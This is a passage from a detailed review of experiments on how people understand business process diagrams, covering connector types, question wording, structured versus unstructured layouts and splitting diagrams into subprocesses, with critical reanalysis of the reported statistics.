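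Melcher and Seese also object that several metrics changed at once from one diagram to the next. A controlled experiment would vary one metric, such as connector degree, and hold everything else constant. They add that the analysis tested mainly for linear relationships. If comprehension held steady up to some connector degree and then fell sharply, a linear correlation could miss the pattern.

Several metrics, including structuredness, did not have the expected sign. In the industrial diagrams, however, structuredness was one of the two best predictors of errors. This difference could mean that structure matters more to people drawing diagrams than to people reading them, but the twelve diagrams are a poor test of that because they were not designed to differ in structure.

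Vanderfeesten and colleagues later added a 21st metric, cross-connectivity, to the same data. It did not correlate significantly with the score by itself, but it improved the regression. Mendling and Strembeck then tested 42 students and practitioners on six other diagrams, and only separability correlated significantly with the number of correct answers. If connector degree and density were strong general causes of misreading, they would probably correlate significantly with comprehension more consistently.

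The researchers held the number of tasks constant, so their experiment cannot show that size matters, although they also suggest that it does. No student read a diagram of 10 tasks or of 60. The number of arcs could still vary, and the results are compatible with a link between arcs and mistakes.

### Differences between readers

Reijers and Mendling found that personal factors explained more of the variation in individual scores than diagram factors did (0.158 against 0.061). The R² of 79 percent is much higher because it refers to the twelve mean scores. Averaging over some 70 readers removes nearly all the differences between people, leaving mostly differences between diagrams. The metrics in this study are of little use for predicting whether a particular person will understand a particular diagram.

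Eight professionals averaged 5.83 points, compared with 6.92 for the students. Eight people are too few to conclude that professionals read diagrams worse, and the students had the advantage of recent courses. Mendling, Recker and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger test, reported in *An Empirical Review of the Connection Between Model Viewer Characteristics*. They first reviewed earlier experiments and found that in most of them the reader's background was a side issue, if it was recorded at all. Some experimenters asked for years of experience, while others counted diagrams or gave a knowledge test, so the results were hard to compare.

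The researchers then put a test online from November 2009 to October 2010. Participants read five BPMN diagrams with letters for task names and answered six yes/no questions about each. Each diagram had a tidy version and an untidy one with 4 to 23 crossing lines, and each participant saw a mixture. Of the 2,199 people who started, 778 finished. After removing repeat visitors, implausible answers and people who had scored below 2 out of 7 on a knowledge test, they had 333 students and 197 practitioners.

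The table lists the factors that predicted the number of correct answers. Partial η² is the share of the variance that a factor explains after accounting for the others. By convention, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one.

| Factor | Diagrams with a significant effect | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the knowledge test | 5 of 5 | 0.06–0.12 |
| Self-rated familiarity with BPMN | 5 of 5 | 0.03–0.06 |
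| Diagrams read and drawn in the past year | 4 of 5 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Tidy or untidy layout | 4 of 5 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Days of training and self-study in the past year | none | – |
| Years since starting process modeling | none | – |
| Student or practitioner | none | – |

Practitioners scored higher on average in all ten comparisons (five diagrams, two layouts), by about half a question out of six. The difference was not significant once the analysis controlled for knowledge, familiarity and recent practice. A job title or a long career is therefore a poor basis for choosing someone to read a diagram, and a seven-question test is a better one. The study may understate the importance of knowledge, because it left out the people who knew least.

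According to the printed results, students felt more familiar with BPMN than practitioners did, and people who had read and drawn more diagrams felt less familiar with it (a correlation of −0.37). Both findings would make sense if low numbers on the seven-point scale meant agreement, in which case the practitioners were the more familiar group.

Some scores were very low. Students with at least basic training in process modeling averaged only 3.15 correct answers out of six on the untidy version of one diagram. The questions were yes/no, so guessing would give an average of 3.

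Readers are also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 73-student study, perceived difficulty correlated only 0.234 with the score, so the ratings accounted for about 5 percent of the variance in scores.

### Which connectors cause mistakes

A score for a whole diagram cannot show which part of it misled the reader, so in *Influence factors for local comprehensibility of process models*, Figl and Laue (2015) analyzed single questions. They reanalyzed data from their 2011 experiment, so this is not an independent replication. They sorted the questions by what a reader had to understand to answer them: a plain sequence, an AND block, an XOR block, a loop, or a combination of at least two of the last three.

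They also divided the students by their score on a knowledge test, leaving out those in the middle, which gave 72 students with lower knowledge and 84 with higher knowledge. They dropped three of the 64 questions because students who did well overall did no better on them than the rest. This is a normal way to remove badly worded questions, but it can also remove questions that strong and weak readers alike tend to get wrong.

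The table shows the results for the remaining 61 questions. Ease is the mean rating, with 7 for "very easy".

| Needed for the answer | Correct, lower knowledge | Correct, higher knowledge | Ease, lower knowledge | Ease, higher knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 81% | 87% | 4.57 | 5.22 |
| XOR | 75% | 82% | 4.64 | 5.12 |
| AND | 72% | 82% | 4.52 | 5.00 |
| Compound | 63% | 74% | 3.83 | 4.65 |
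| Loop | 54% | 78% | 3.96 | 4.80 |

Students made the most mistakes on loops, and nearly all of the extra mistakes came from those with less knowledge. These students were 24 percentage points behind the others on loops, compared with 6 to 11 points on everything else. Figl and Laue suggest that experienced readers have learned to recognize a loop as a single pattern, which leaves more working memory for the question.

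Part of the gap has a simpler explanation. Both test items that the researchers quote concern loops. One is about whether exclusive choices can model repetition, and the other is about whether a task inside a loop must run at least once. So students who didn't understand loops were more likely to be put in the lower group.

XOR and AND blocks did not differ significantly in difficulty, and the new analysis supports none of the conflicting rankings from earlier work. Sánchez-González and colleagues had concluded that XOR is harder, while Weitlaner and colleagues had found slightly lower scores for concurrency. A scheme for weighting program code, not based on any experiment, had rated parallel execution as four times as difficult as a sequence.

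A loop in BPMN consists of the same two connectors as an ordinary choice, an XOR-split and an XOR-join, but with the join first. A metric that only counts XOR connectors gives both the same value, although students found loops significantly harder.

The experiment did not test OR connectors, because Figl and Laue left them out as rare in practice. They cite work showing that in everyday language people tend to take "or" to mean one or the other but not both. Somebody who reads an OR-split this way would miss every run in which two branches start. An OR-join should be harder still, because its behavior depends on which branches started. These are good reasons to expect readers to make mistakes. In the SAP diagrams, additional OR-joins went with more errors, but those errors were made in drawing the diagrams. Neither study measured how often readers get an OR-join wrong.

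The distance between two tasks in the tree of nested blocks affected scores more than connector type did. As distance rose from 1 to 5, correct answers fell from 84 to 61 percent among students with less knowledge and from 91 to 71 percent among those with more. The decline was about equally steep in both groups, whereas the difficulty with loops differed between them. Training may teach people what a loop does, but it does not seem to reduce the added difficulty of tracing a path through several nested blocks. Scores rose again beyond distance 5, but few questions covered those distances.

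This could explain why Mendling and colleagues had found no significant link between a diagram's nesting depth and its overall score. If only one part of a diagram is deeply nested and none of the questions involve it, the nesting doesn't affect the score, even if it would badly mislead anyone who had to use that part.

### How the choice of questions changes the score

Figl and Laue also found that students judged false statements correctly more often than true ones. Students with lower knowledge judged 79 percent of the false statements and 71 percent of the true ones correctly, and those with higher knowledge 87 and 80 percent. Figl and Laue had expected true statements to be easier, because a diagram shows what can happen and a true statement agrees with it. But a reader can reject a false statement by finding one counterexample, while confirming a true one can mean ruling out every exception.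 The same readers will therefore score better on the same diagram if the test has more false statements.

The wording of the questions matters even more. Melcher and Seese gave 18 students a diagram with only five tasks, so they could ask every possible question of each type. Nine students answered 20 questions about order and 5 about repetition, and the other nine answered 10 about concurrency and 10 about exclusiveness. The mean scores were 93 percent for repetition, 90 percent for exclusiveness, 88 percent for concurrency and only 48 percent for order.

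Order was the easiest of the four in Figl and Laue's experiment, at 85 percent. The reversal probably has more to do with the questions than with the diagrams. Melcher and Seese asked whether A finishes before B starts in every run, in some runs or in none. A always runs first, but B does not run every time, so the right answer is "in some". Eight of the nine students chose "in every run", and the ninth chose "in none". All nine gave the same answers for A and C, A and D, and A and E. The eight most likely understood the diagram but took the question to mean "whenever both run". Figl and Laue's version begins with "if A as well as B are executed", which removes the ambiguity.

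Even with clear wording, a small selection of questions can give a misleading result. Melcher and Seese calculated what the score for order would have been for every possible selection from their 20 questions. The next table shows how much the score varied and how often it fell outside the full set's 95 percent confidence interval of 29 to 66 percent.

| Questions asked | Standard deviation of the score | Selections outside the interval |
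|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 points | 55% |
| 2 | 22 points | 61% |
| 5 | 13 points | 18% |
| 8 | 9 points | 5% |
| 10 | 7 points | 1% |

The effect was weaker for the other three types, where nearly all the questions were easy. The exact figures aren't reliable, because the study had only nine students per group and one tiny diagram, but the problem is general. Figl and Laue mention a later experiment by Melcher and colleagues in which 42 students read a diagram of 12 tasks, and scores again differed between the four types of question.

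A diagram with 25 tasks, like those in the 73-student study, allows 600 questions about order, 300 each about concurrency and exclusiveness, and 25 about repetition. The students answered eight of these 1,225 questions for each diagram. Melcher and Seese criticize the researchers for not explaining how they chose which tasks to ask about.

Figl and Laue's data give a rough idea of how much the choice of questions could matter. Among questions of the same type, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points for order, 10 for concurrency, 11 for repetition and 24 for exclusiveness. If an experimenter draws two questions of each type at random, the choice alone typically changes a diagram's mean score by about 0.4 points. That is enough to explain the whole spread from 6.8 to 7.4 among the diagrams other than model L. Model L scored at least 1.3 points below all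 of them, which is much harder to explain by the choice of questions.

The same difficulty affects comparisons across the wider literature. Figl's *Comprehension of Procedural Visual Business Process Models* reviews forty empirical studies that measure comprehension objectively. Many papers in the field report experiments without discussing how the questions were selected, so a difference in results between two experiments can come from the diagrams, the readers or the questions. Comparisons within one experiment are safer if the questions about each diagram involve similar connectors and similar distances between tasks.

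## Matched splits and joins: experiments on structured diagrams

Structuredness predicted formal errors well in the industrial diagrams, but it did not predict scores well in the 73-student study. Both results come from comparing diagrams of different procedures, so the structured diagrams may have shown easier procedures. A fairer test is to draw the same procedure as a structured and an unstructured diagram and give both to readers.

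### The same procedure with and without matching connectors

Polyvyanyy, García-Bañuelos and Dumas give the example of a payment request. The company either rejects the request and informs the customer, or the payment goes ahead by cash or cheque. Either kind of payment starts two tasks that can run at the same time, the account update and the approval.

In the unstructured drawing, "pay by cash" and "pay by cheque" each have their own AND-split. Both splits send one arc to the account update and one to the approval, so each of these tasks needs an XOR-join in front of it. A single AND-join behind the two tasks serves both splits. The structured drawing merges the two ways of paying first, after which one AND-split is enough. Mäesalu (2011), in *Complexity and Understandability Comparison between Unstructured and Structured Business Process Models*, counts 15 elements in the first drawing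 and 13 in the second. (The second still uses one three-way XOR-split for both rejection and method of payment. Strict bracket matching would need another split, for a total of 14.)

More often, structuring adds elements. Suppose a shop inspects returned goods, restocks the items that look fine and tests the rest. It then restocks the tested items that work and scraps the others. In the unstructured diagram, an XOR-join before "restock" takes one arc from the inspection split and one from the test split, so it doesn't belong to either split alone. A structured diagram has to join the branches of the test split before those of the inspection split, so "restock" must appear twice, once on a branch of each split.

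| | Payment, unstructured | Payment, structured | Returns, unstructured | Returns, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tasks | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Connectors | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| All elements | 15 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Arcs | 18 | 15 | 11 | 12 |

The shop's diagram grows by only one element because only one task follows the shared XOR-join. Dumas, La Rosa and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding Business Process Models*, explain that the copying must continue to the end of the smallest enclosing block. If restocking took twelve tasks, the structured version would have twelve extra tasks, plus a second copy of any connectors among them. When researchers structured diagrams from the SAP reference model, they grew by 22 percent on average and by 63 percent at most.

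Some diagrams cannot be structured without changing what they allow. Suppose a baker mixes dough while the oven heats. The baker can wash the bowl once the dough is mixed, but can't bake until the oven is also hot. Every structured version of this procedure adds an unnecessary wait. If washing and baking both follow a block that contains mixing and heating, the baker can't wash the bowl until the oven is hot. If washing follows mixing inside the block, the baker can't bake until the bowl is clean.

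Loops with more than one exit are also hard to structure. Suppose a clerk phones a customer and leaves the loop if the customer answers. If nobody answers, the clerk checks the number, then leaves the loop if it is wrong or waits and calls again if it is right. A structured loop has only one exit, so the diagram would need a variable that records why the clerk stopped and a later split that depends on it. The diagram would look tidier, but part of the control flow would be in the variable.

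### Structuring 59 IBM diagrams

Dumas and colleagues took 59 correct but unstructured diagrams from a collection of 533 that IBM had gathered in its consulting work. They then used BPStruct, a program that restructures diagrams, to produce a version of each that was as structured as possible. Eleven had loops with several exits and remained partly unstructured.

On average, the diagrams grew from 25.2 to 38.1 elements, or by 51 percent. (The paper's figure of 46.5 percent doesn't match its own averages.) The average number of connectors rose from 8.4 to 12.3. Three other metrics fell: density, average connector degree and cross-connectivity, which measures how tightly the nodes are connected. Dumas and colleagues conclude that structuring involves a trade-off between size and these other kinds of complexity.

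The metrics offer only weak support for structure. Density mostly reflects size again, since the number of arcs per node barely changed, from 1.19 to 1.18. Mäesalu, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, had reported the same decline in cross-connectivity a year earlier as a sign that the structured diagrams were *harder* to understand. His reading follows the metric's definition, in which higher values indicate easier diagrams. Connector degree fell by about 3 percent, which is too little to settle the question.

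### Eight pairs of diagrams and 55 students

The same researchers then tested eight of the pairs on students at Queensland University of Technology in October 2011. The diagrams were in BPMN, with letters for task names. Of the 110 students who took part, the researchers analyzed 55, excluding those who had practical experience or gave implausible answers.

Each student read four structured and four unstructured diagrams on paper and never saw both diagrams in a pair. One group had the odd-numbered diagrams in structured form and the other had the even-numbered ones. Every diagram came with six questions, such as whether F can run in the same case as J. The paper gives no reading times, so it can't show whether structure makes reading faster.

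The table shows the mean number of correct answers out of six. The p-values come from an analysis that also took the students' theoretical knowledge into account. Arrows point from the unstructured to the structured version.

| Diagram | Loop | Elements | Connectors | Score, unstructured | Score, structured | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 21 → 30 | 7 → 5 | 4.26 | 4.29 | 0.776 |
| 2 | no | 16 → 24 | 6 → 5 | 4.64 | 4.85 | 0.853 |
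| 3 | yes | 16 → 21 | 6 → 8 | 3.85 | 3.32 | 0.032 |
| 4 | yes | 20 → 33 | 7 → 14 | 4.46 | 5.07 | 0.009 |
| 5 | no | 26 → 32 | 8 → 10 | 4.70 | 4.43 | 0.023 |
| 6 | no | 24 → 27 | 9 → 8 | 4.32 | 4.89 | 0.011 |
| 7 | yes | 18 → 21 | 7 → 8 | 4.56 | 4.18 | 0.121 |
| 8 | yes | 24 → 25 | 8 → 7 | 3.57 | 4.30 | 0.122 |

(For diagram 6, the paper gives the unstructured score as 4.32 in one table and 3.32 in another. Only 4.32 fits the overall mean of 4.35.)

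Structure had no significant effect across the eight pairs as a whole, but diagrams 4 and 6 scored significantly better in structured form, and diagrams 3 and 5 scored significantly better in unstructured form. Dumas and colleagues suggest that structure helps if it doesn't increase the number of connectors. Structuring added connectors in all three diagrams where the unstructured version scored higher, and removed some in four of the five where the structured version scored higher. The increase in size doesn't explain the difference, because diagram 4 grew the most and still scored better when structured. Dumas and colleagues say that eight diagrams are too few for a firm conclusion.

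The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that one group of students was better than the other. The students who had the even-numbered diagrams in structured form averaged 4.56 correct answers per diagram, compared with 4.15 in the other group. They scored higher on every diagram except the first, where the groups were nearly equal. This difference would make structure look helpful in the even-numbered diagrams and harmful in the odd-numbered ones, which is almost exactly the pattern in the table. The adjustment for theoretical knowledge did not remove it.

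Subtracting the 0.41 difference between the groups leaves an effect of structure that ranges from −0.20 to +0.44 questions out of six and averages +0.12. The group difference also makes the connector explanation hard to test, because both predict the same winner for six of the eight diagrams. Their predictions differ only for diagram 1, where the scores were nearly equal, and diagram 4, where the connector explanation fails. The experiment is decent evidence that structure makes no large difference on average for novices, but poor evidence about which diagrams benefit from structure.

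### Readers who miss the second copy

In Mäesalu's smaller experiment at the University of Tartu, eight students read unstructured diagrams and eight others read the structured versions, with about 30 seconds per question. The structured group scored about 4 percent lower, even though it had done better on a theory test. With eight people per group, the overall difference means little, but the answers to some individual questions give some idea of how duplicated tasks mislead people.

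One question was whether task C can run after task E. All eight students with the unstructured diagram correctly answered that it can, but three of the eight with the structured version got it wrong. The structured version has two copies of each task. The first C comes before the first E, and the copies that make the answer "yes" are inside a loop further along. Mäesalu suspects the three students stopped at the first pair they found. Nobody had told them that a task could appear twice, so a warning or a visible mark on duplicated tasks might have prevented some mistakes.

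Structure seems to have helped on another question, which asked whether F could run after B. Only four of eight students answered correctly from the unstructured diagram, compared with all eight from the structured one. In the unstructured version, one path after B leads straight to a join from which F can't be reached, and Mäesalu thinks some students stopped looking there. Duplicating tasks separates paths that would otherwise cross or merge, so each path is easier to follow. But to answer a question about a task, the reader must then find every copy of it.

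### Why structure prevents errors without helping readers as much

Structure has a much clearer benefit for authors. A fully structured diagram can't contain the deadlock or the double frying in the pancake example, however easy it is to read. Part of the link between structuredness and formal errors is therefore a matter of logic, and that part isn't evidence about comprehension.

Laue and Mendling (2008) studied the link between structuredness and errors in *The Impact of Structuredness on Error Probability of Process Models*, and later authors cite their work for the finding that structured diagrams contain fewer errors. However, Dumas and colleagues point out that such studies did not include structured and unstructured versions of the same procedure. Most unstructured diagrams are also free of formal errors. When Mendling and colleagues tested their 2012 thresholds on 429 diagrams, the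 structuredness threshold of 0.79 caught only 30 percent of the faulty ones, and about three out of four diagrams it flagged were correct.

Structuring a diagram can help its author prevent deadlocks but make more work for its reader. If the diagram is already correct, there is no deadlock to prevent, and the reader still has to deal with the duplicated tasks and extra length. BPStruct can't be used to repair faulty diagrams either, because it accepts only diagrams that are already sound.

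The literature often treats the two benefits as one. In *Towards the Development of Stylized Facts on the Understandability of Graphical Business*, Houy, Fettke and Loos (2016) reviewed 24 studies that address whether structured diagrams are easier to understand, and concluded that they are. They list 25 passages from 18 studies in support of their main statement of this conclusion, but give only three of them, from two studies, their highest grade of evidence. Two of the three come from the threshold study, which counted formal errors, and the third is about limits on connectors. Most of the other 22 passages are arguments that cite earlier work.

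The review counts Dumas and colleagues among the supporters because of two introductory sentences that repeat the usual advice, and it leaves their mixed experimental result out of the contrary findings. The only contrary finding it lists is from Mendling and Strembeck's experiment, in which structuredness had zero correlation with correct answers. The 24 studies are much weaker evidence that structured diagrams are easier to understand than their number suggests.

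### Nesting depth

Structuring can also increase nesting depth. In the returns example, "scrap" is inside two blocks in the structured drawing, so its depth is 2. Mendling's formula gives the unstructured drawing a depth of 1, as it did for the loan request. Minimizing depth can therefore sometimes conflict with maximizing structure.

The direct evidence on nesting depth is mixed. Depth had no significant link with overall scores in the 73-student study, but Figl and Laue's students did worse on questions about tasks that were several blocks apart. In experiments by Sánchez-González and colleagues, summarized by Houy and colleagues, greater depth and greater connector mismatch went with longer reading times. Only 3 of the 11 metrics tested correlated with the number of correct answers. Readers may therefore cope with deep nesting by taking more time, which would not show up in an experiment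 that measures only correct answers. However, the number of nodes also correlated with reading time, so the extra time could be due to size as much as to nesting.

Nobody seems to have varied depth in process diagrams while holding everything else constant. The nearest comparison comes from UML statecharts, which show a system's states and the events that move it between them. A composite state is a box that contains other states. Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues (2009) combined five experiments in a meta-analysis to test whether composite states make statecharts easier to understand. The participants included students and professionals.

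The results were inconclusive. They cast doubt on whether composite states help people understand or memorize a diagram, and suggested a benefit only for acquiring knowledge from it. An earlier experiment by the same group had more favorable results, at least for people with prior experience of composite states. According to the 2009 analysis, experience and diagram size also affected the results.

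Composite states are only loosely comparable to split-and-join blocks in process diagrams. A composite state has a visible border, and one arc from that border can replace separate arcs from all the states inside. A split-and-join block has no border, so the reader has to work out where it ends, and nesting it doesn't save any arcs. If even nesting composite states has no reliable benefit, there is little reason to expect one from nesting blocks.

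### Finishing one block at a time

Structure may also matter in how people draw a diagram. Claes, Vanderfeesten and colleagues (2015), in *Tying Process Model Quality to the Modeling Process*, asked 103 graduate students in Eindhoven to draw a BPMN diagram of the preparations for an aircraft's take-off. All worked from the same written description, so differences between the diagrams could not come from the procedure. The software recorded every element a student created, moved or deleted. An expert then replayed the recordings and counted how many blocks each student had under construction at once.

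A diagram passed if it had a clear meaning and was sound after small repairs, such as adding a missing start event. Of the 103 diagrams, 54 passed. The students who drew these had worked on fewer blocks at once (p = 0.028) and had completed more of their blocks without starting anything else in between (p = 0.030). Both differences are about 0.44 standard deviations, which is noticeable, but the groups still overlap a lot. The successful students also finished faster and, when they repositioned an element, moved it fewer times.

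Claes and colleagues call the outcome understandability, but no readers took part, so it measures formal correctness. It is also unclear whether working in blocks prevents mistakes. Finishing one block before starting the next could reduce the load on working memory, as they propose, or students who understood the procedure from the start could be more likely to work in blocks, draw quickly and make fewer mistakes. An experiment that told half the students to work in blocks could help separate these explanations. The method adds no elements to the diagram, so it is worth trying anyway.

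### When structure is worth extra elements

Matching splits and joins are a sensible default for a new diagram because they rule out deadlocks as the author draws it. Avoiding deadlocks is worth duplicating a few tasks, especially if nobody will formally check the diagram.

The case for restructuring is weaker once a diagram has passed such a check. If the structured version is smaller, as in the payment example, restructuring has little downside. If it needs one or two copies of a simple task, the choice can depend on whether it removes a confusing tangle of arcs, and the copies should be marked so that readers know to look for the others. Long duplicated stretches are hard to justify when the average gain in the experiment was about an eighth of a question out of six. If a diagram of 35 elements grew by the average in the IBM collection, it would have 53, above the usual limit of 50. Anyone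 who later changes a duplicated task has to change every copy.

A diagram should stay unstructured if structuring it would add a wait that the procedure doesn't need, because even a reader who understands the new version perfectly will get the wrong idea of the procedure. If the only obstacle to structuring is a long stretch that has to appear twice, the author can move it to a subprocess, so that each copy takes up one element in the main diagram.

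## Splitting a large diagram into subprocesses

A subprocess is a part of a diagram that has its own page and appears in the main diagram as a single task. The usual advice is to split a diagram with more than 50 elements into subprocesses, which shortens each page without shortening the procedure. Suppose an author moves three parts of a 60-element diagram, with 12 elements each, into subprocesses. The main diagram shrinks to 27 elements, made up of the 24 that stay behind and three tasks that stand for the subprocesses. Each subprocess needs its own start and end event, so it has 14 elements. Every page is now far below the limit, but the four pages together have 69 elements, so a reader who needs the whole procedure has nine more elements to read than before, even though the main diagram is less than half its original size.

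### Hiding detail and dividing attention

In *Expressiveness and Understandability Considerations of Hierarchy in Declarative Business Process Models* (2015), Zugal, Soffer and colleagues attribute the benefits and drawbacks of splitting a diagram to two opposing effects, which they call abstraction and fragmentation.

Abstraction lets the reader skip irrelevant detail. Zugal and colleagues give the example of writing a scientific paper. A reader who wants to know whether a paper can be accepted after it has been written only needs to look at three tasks on the main page ("complete writing paper", "submit paper" and "get acceptance") and can ignore the steps inside "submit paper". They also expect the larger steps to make the overall pattern easier to see, in this case that the author keeps revising the paper until it is accepted.

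Fragmentation is the drawback of dividing the information between pages. If a question involves tasks on two pages, the reader has to find both pages, remember the first while reading the second, and work out how they fit together.

On its own, this account can explain any result, because better comprehension can be attributed to abstraction and worse comprehension to fragmentation. It becomes testable only if the experimenter separates questions about a single subprocess from questions about several. Splitting should then help readers answer the first kind, and either help less with the second kind or make those questions harder.

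In one experiment, the same group had nine people read four processes, with and without subprocesses. The readers reported less mental effort with subprocesses but did not answer more questions correctly. Nine people are too few to rule out even a fairly large effect on the answers.

### Two diagrams and 28 consultants

Reijers, Mendling and Dijkman (2011) point out in *Human and automatic modularizations of process models to enhance their comprehension* that no solid evidence supports the widespread use of subprocesses. In their experiment, 28 consultants answered questions about the control flow of two real processes. Each process had one version with everything in a single diagram and another with subprocesses. The diagrams were workflow nets, a kind of Petri net for business processes.

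Readers understood one process better when its diagram was split into subprocesses, but for the other process the two versions did not differ significantly. The researchers suspect that splitting helped more in the one case because that diagram had more subprocesses, and they conclude only cautiously that splitting helps. Their caution is justified because diagrams of different processes also differ in many other ways. *On the usefulness of subprocesses in business process models* (2010), the report version of the same work, attributes the benefit to "information hiding". Reijers and Mendling also suggested that the effect might depend on whether a question concerns one part of the diagram or several.

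### Flat diagrams, frames and separate pages

In a much larger comparison in 2015 and 2016, 60 employees of a large company and then 140 graduate students read two of the company's quality management processes in BPMN, each in one of three forms. The first was a flat diagram. The second added frames, called groups in BPMN, around related tasks. The third had collapsed subprocesses, so the main diagram showed each one as a single task and separate diagrams showed the details. Experts from the company had checked the choice of subprocesses.

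Half of the readers used paper, with the main diagrams on A3 sheets and the subprocesses on separate A3 sheets, six to a sheet. The other half used a screen. They could zoom and move around in a flat diagram, and in a diagram with subprocesses, each subprocess popped up when the mouse pointer was over its task. Readers answered nine multiple-choice questions about each process. Three required information from one subprocess, three from only the main diagram, and three from both. The next table shows how the form of the diagram affected the number of correct answers.

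| Where the answer is | Effect of the form | p |
|---|---|---|
| One subprocess | Lower scores with collapsed subprocesses | 0.003 |
| Main diagram | Not significant | 0.27 |
| Main diagram and subprocess | Not significant | 0.69 |
| All nine questions | Not significant | 0.09 |

(The published p-value for the first row is 0.01, but the test statistic of 11.65 corresponds to 0.003.)

This is nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. Readers did worse only on questions about one subprocess, where hiding the rest should have helped most. They did not do noticeably better on questions about the main diagram, where the collapsed form hides everything irrelevant. The researchers think that readers had trouble finding the right subprocess, and that seeing a subprocess in its surroundings helps people understand it. The first explanation fits the theory if fragmentation includes the effort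 of getting from the main diagram to a single other page.

The effect was small, however. The form of the diagram explained about 3 percent of the variation in scores on the questions about one subprocess, according to a common estimate based on the test statistic. The statistical tests also seem to treat the 400 scores as independent, although each of the 200 readers contributed two. Readers scored higher on paper than on a screen (p = 0.01), but this explained only about 1.6 percent of the variation. Among the students, who took a test of their modeling knowledge, that knowledge explained about 11 percent, so differences between readers mattered more than the form of the diagram, as in the earlier experiments.

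Readers also rated the flat diagrams as easier to understand than those with collapsed subprocesses (p = 0.01). Neither form had a significant advantage in correct answers per minute. Scores did not differ significantly between flat diagrams with and without frames, so frames seem to be a harmless way to show which tasks belong together. The researchers recommend frames over separate pages where comprehension is critical.

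However, when Figl, Koschmider and Kriglstein asked 15 modeling experts how best to show a hierarchy of diagrams, the experts preferred separate pages to subprocesses expanded in place, partly because they found the resulting design simpler. Nobody tested the experts' understanding, and the company's readers never saw expanded subprocesses, so the two results can't be compared directly. But experts can prefer a simpler main page even if it doesn't help other people find an answer.

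### Questions that cross from one page to another

Schreiber, Abbad-Andaloussi and Weber (2024), in *On the cognitive and behavioral effects of abstraction and fragmentation*, used an eye tracker to study how people combine information from separate pages. They divided a logistics process with 41 tasks into six fragments of 6 to 8 tasks each. Data connect the fragments, which, unlike subprocesses, do not belong to a main diagram. For example, the fragment for scanning a container can start only once the container has the status "lifted".

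The 46 participants were mostly researchers and students, and all had an introduction to the notation. They judged whether eight statements were correct. Four statements were about two tasks in the same fragment, such as whether one has to run before the other, and four were about tasks in different fragments. The screen showed only one fragment at a time.

| | Same fragment | Different fragments |
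|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 97.8% | 73.9% |
| Time per statement | 54 s | 118 s |
| Time until the reader had seen both tasks | 28 s | 45 s |
| Time after that | 25 s | 78 s |
| Perceived difficulty (0 = very easy, 4 = very difficult) | 0.62 | 1.89 |

(The two partial times exclude two participants whose eye movements the device could not record properly, so they do not add up exactly to the total.)

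Participants gave 4 wrong answers out of 184 on statements about single fragments and 48 out of 184 on statements about different fragments, so they got 73.9 percent of the second kind right. A guess has an even chance of being right, so if participants guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to only about 48 percent of the statements about different fragments. On those statements, 29 people did worse than on the statements about single fragments, 17 did equally well, and nobody did better.

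When the two tasks were in different fragments, participants took 17 seconds longer to find them and 53 seconds longer to do the rest of the work. Schreiber and colleagues call these phases search and inference, but the second phase probably included more searching. After finding both tasks, participants looked at a narrower set of elements if the tasks were in one fragment. Their gaze stayed as scattered as before if the tasks were in different fragments, probably because they still had to find the data that connected the fragments. Better search functions or links may therefore help, but a link that only leads to the named task would address only the 17-second delay.

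Schreiber and colleagues attribute the difference to fragmentation, but they had no flat version of the process for comparison. Tasks in different fragments would also be farther apart than tasks in the same fragment if the whole process were on one page. In Figl and Laue's experiment with flat diagrams, scores fell by 20 to 23 percentage points as the distance between tasks rose from 1 to 5, nearly as much as the 24-point difference here. Questions that required both the main diagram and a subprocess were also about equally hard for the company's readers in all three forms. Some of the difficulty that Schreiber and colleagues measured may therefore come from having to connect distant parts of a procedure, wherever those parts are drawn.

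The fragments were also connected in an unfamiliar way. Participants could follow arcs to relate two tasks in the same fragment, but they had to track changes in the data to relate tasks in different fragments. This could have made statements about tasks in different fragments harder even with all six fragments on one large sheet.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "global". In the company experiments, readers could answer a "global" question from the main diagram alone. Schreiber and colleagues use the term for questions that involve two fragments, and so at least two pages. The reader's task depends on how many pages a question involves and how easy they are to find.

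The results of Reijers and colleagues conflict more seriously with those from the company. The consultants benefited from subprocesses in one of two diagrams, whereas the company's readers did not benefit on any kind of question. Size alone may not explain the difference. Hiding detail should help more when there is more of it, and according to Zugal and colleagues, earlier studies of various kinds of diagram found no benefit or even harm from hierarchy in small diagrams and some benefit in large ones. But the company's diagrams were large too, although they fit on an A3 sheet, so readers could see the whole process without turning a page. Splitting may be more useful when the flat version no longer fits on one legible sheet, but none of these experiments tested this by varying the size of the same diagram.

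The questions also differed. The consultants answered questions about control flow, such as the order of tasks, but only two of the nine questions about the company's first process concerned control flow alone. Others also covered people and documents, such as who receives a certain report. The company's diagrams also showed messages between departments, and a collapsed subprocess can hide the step that sends a message. A diagram with many such messages may be a poor candidate for splitting, even if the order of its tasks is simple.

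The effect of how readers navigate between diagrams is harder to assess. Sheets of paper can lie side by side, a pop-up appears on top of the main diagram, and participants in the eye-tracking experiment had to open one file after another. The company experiments compared paper with screens, but their published tests do not show whether collapsed subprocesses worked better on separate sheets or in pop-ups. The advantage of paper may have little to do with subprocesses, because students used their own laptops and paper readers often followed the arcs with a finger, which is harder on a screen.

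Familiarity with the procedure may also help. The employees knew little about BPMN but gave more correct answers than the students, though they took longer over each correct answer. Twenty-six of the 60 had worked on one of the processes or knew it moderately well. Such a reader can guess what a subprocess contains from its name, without having to open it as a stranger would. Another possible explanation, which the researchers consider likely, is that the employees took the test more seriously.

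The case for splitting is probably strongest when part of a process occurs more than once. If the same twelve tasks appear in two places, a subprocess lets the reader study them once and recognize them the second time. The company experiments could not test this because neither of the company's processes had a repeated part.

### Where to cut

In an ordinary process diagram, an author can move any part with one entry and one exit into a subprocess without changing what the diagram allows. The frying loop in the pancake diagram is such a part, because one arc leads in from the AND-join, one leads out to the toppings, and the arc that returns a pale pancake to the pan stays inside. On the main page, a single task called "fry until brown" can replace the loop.

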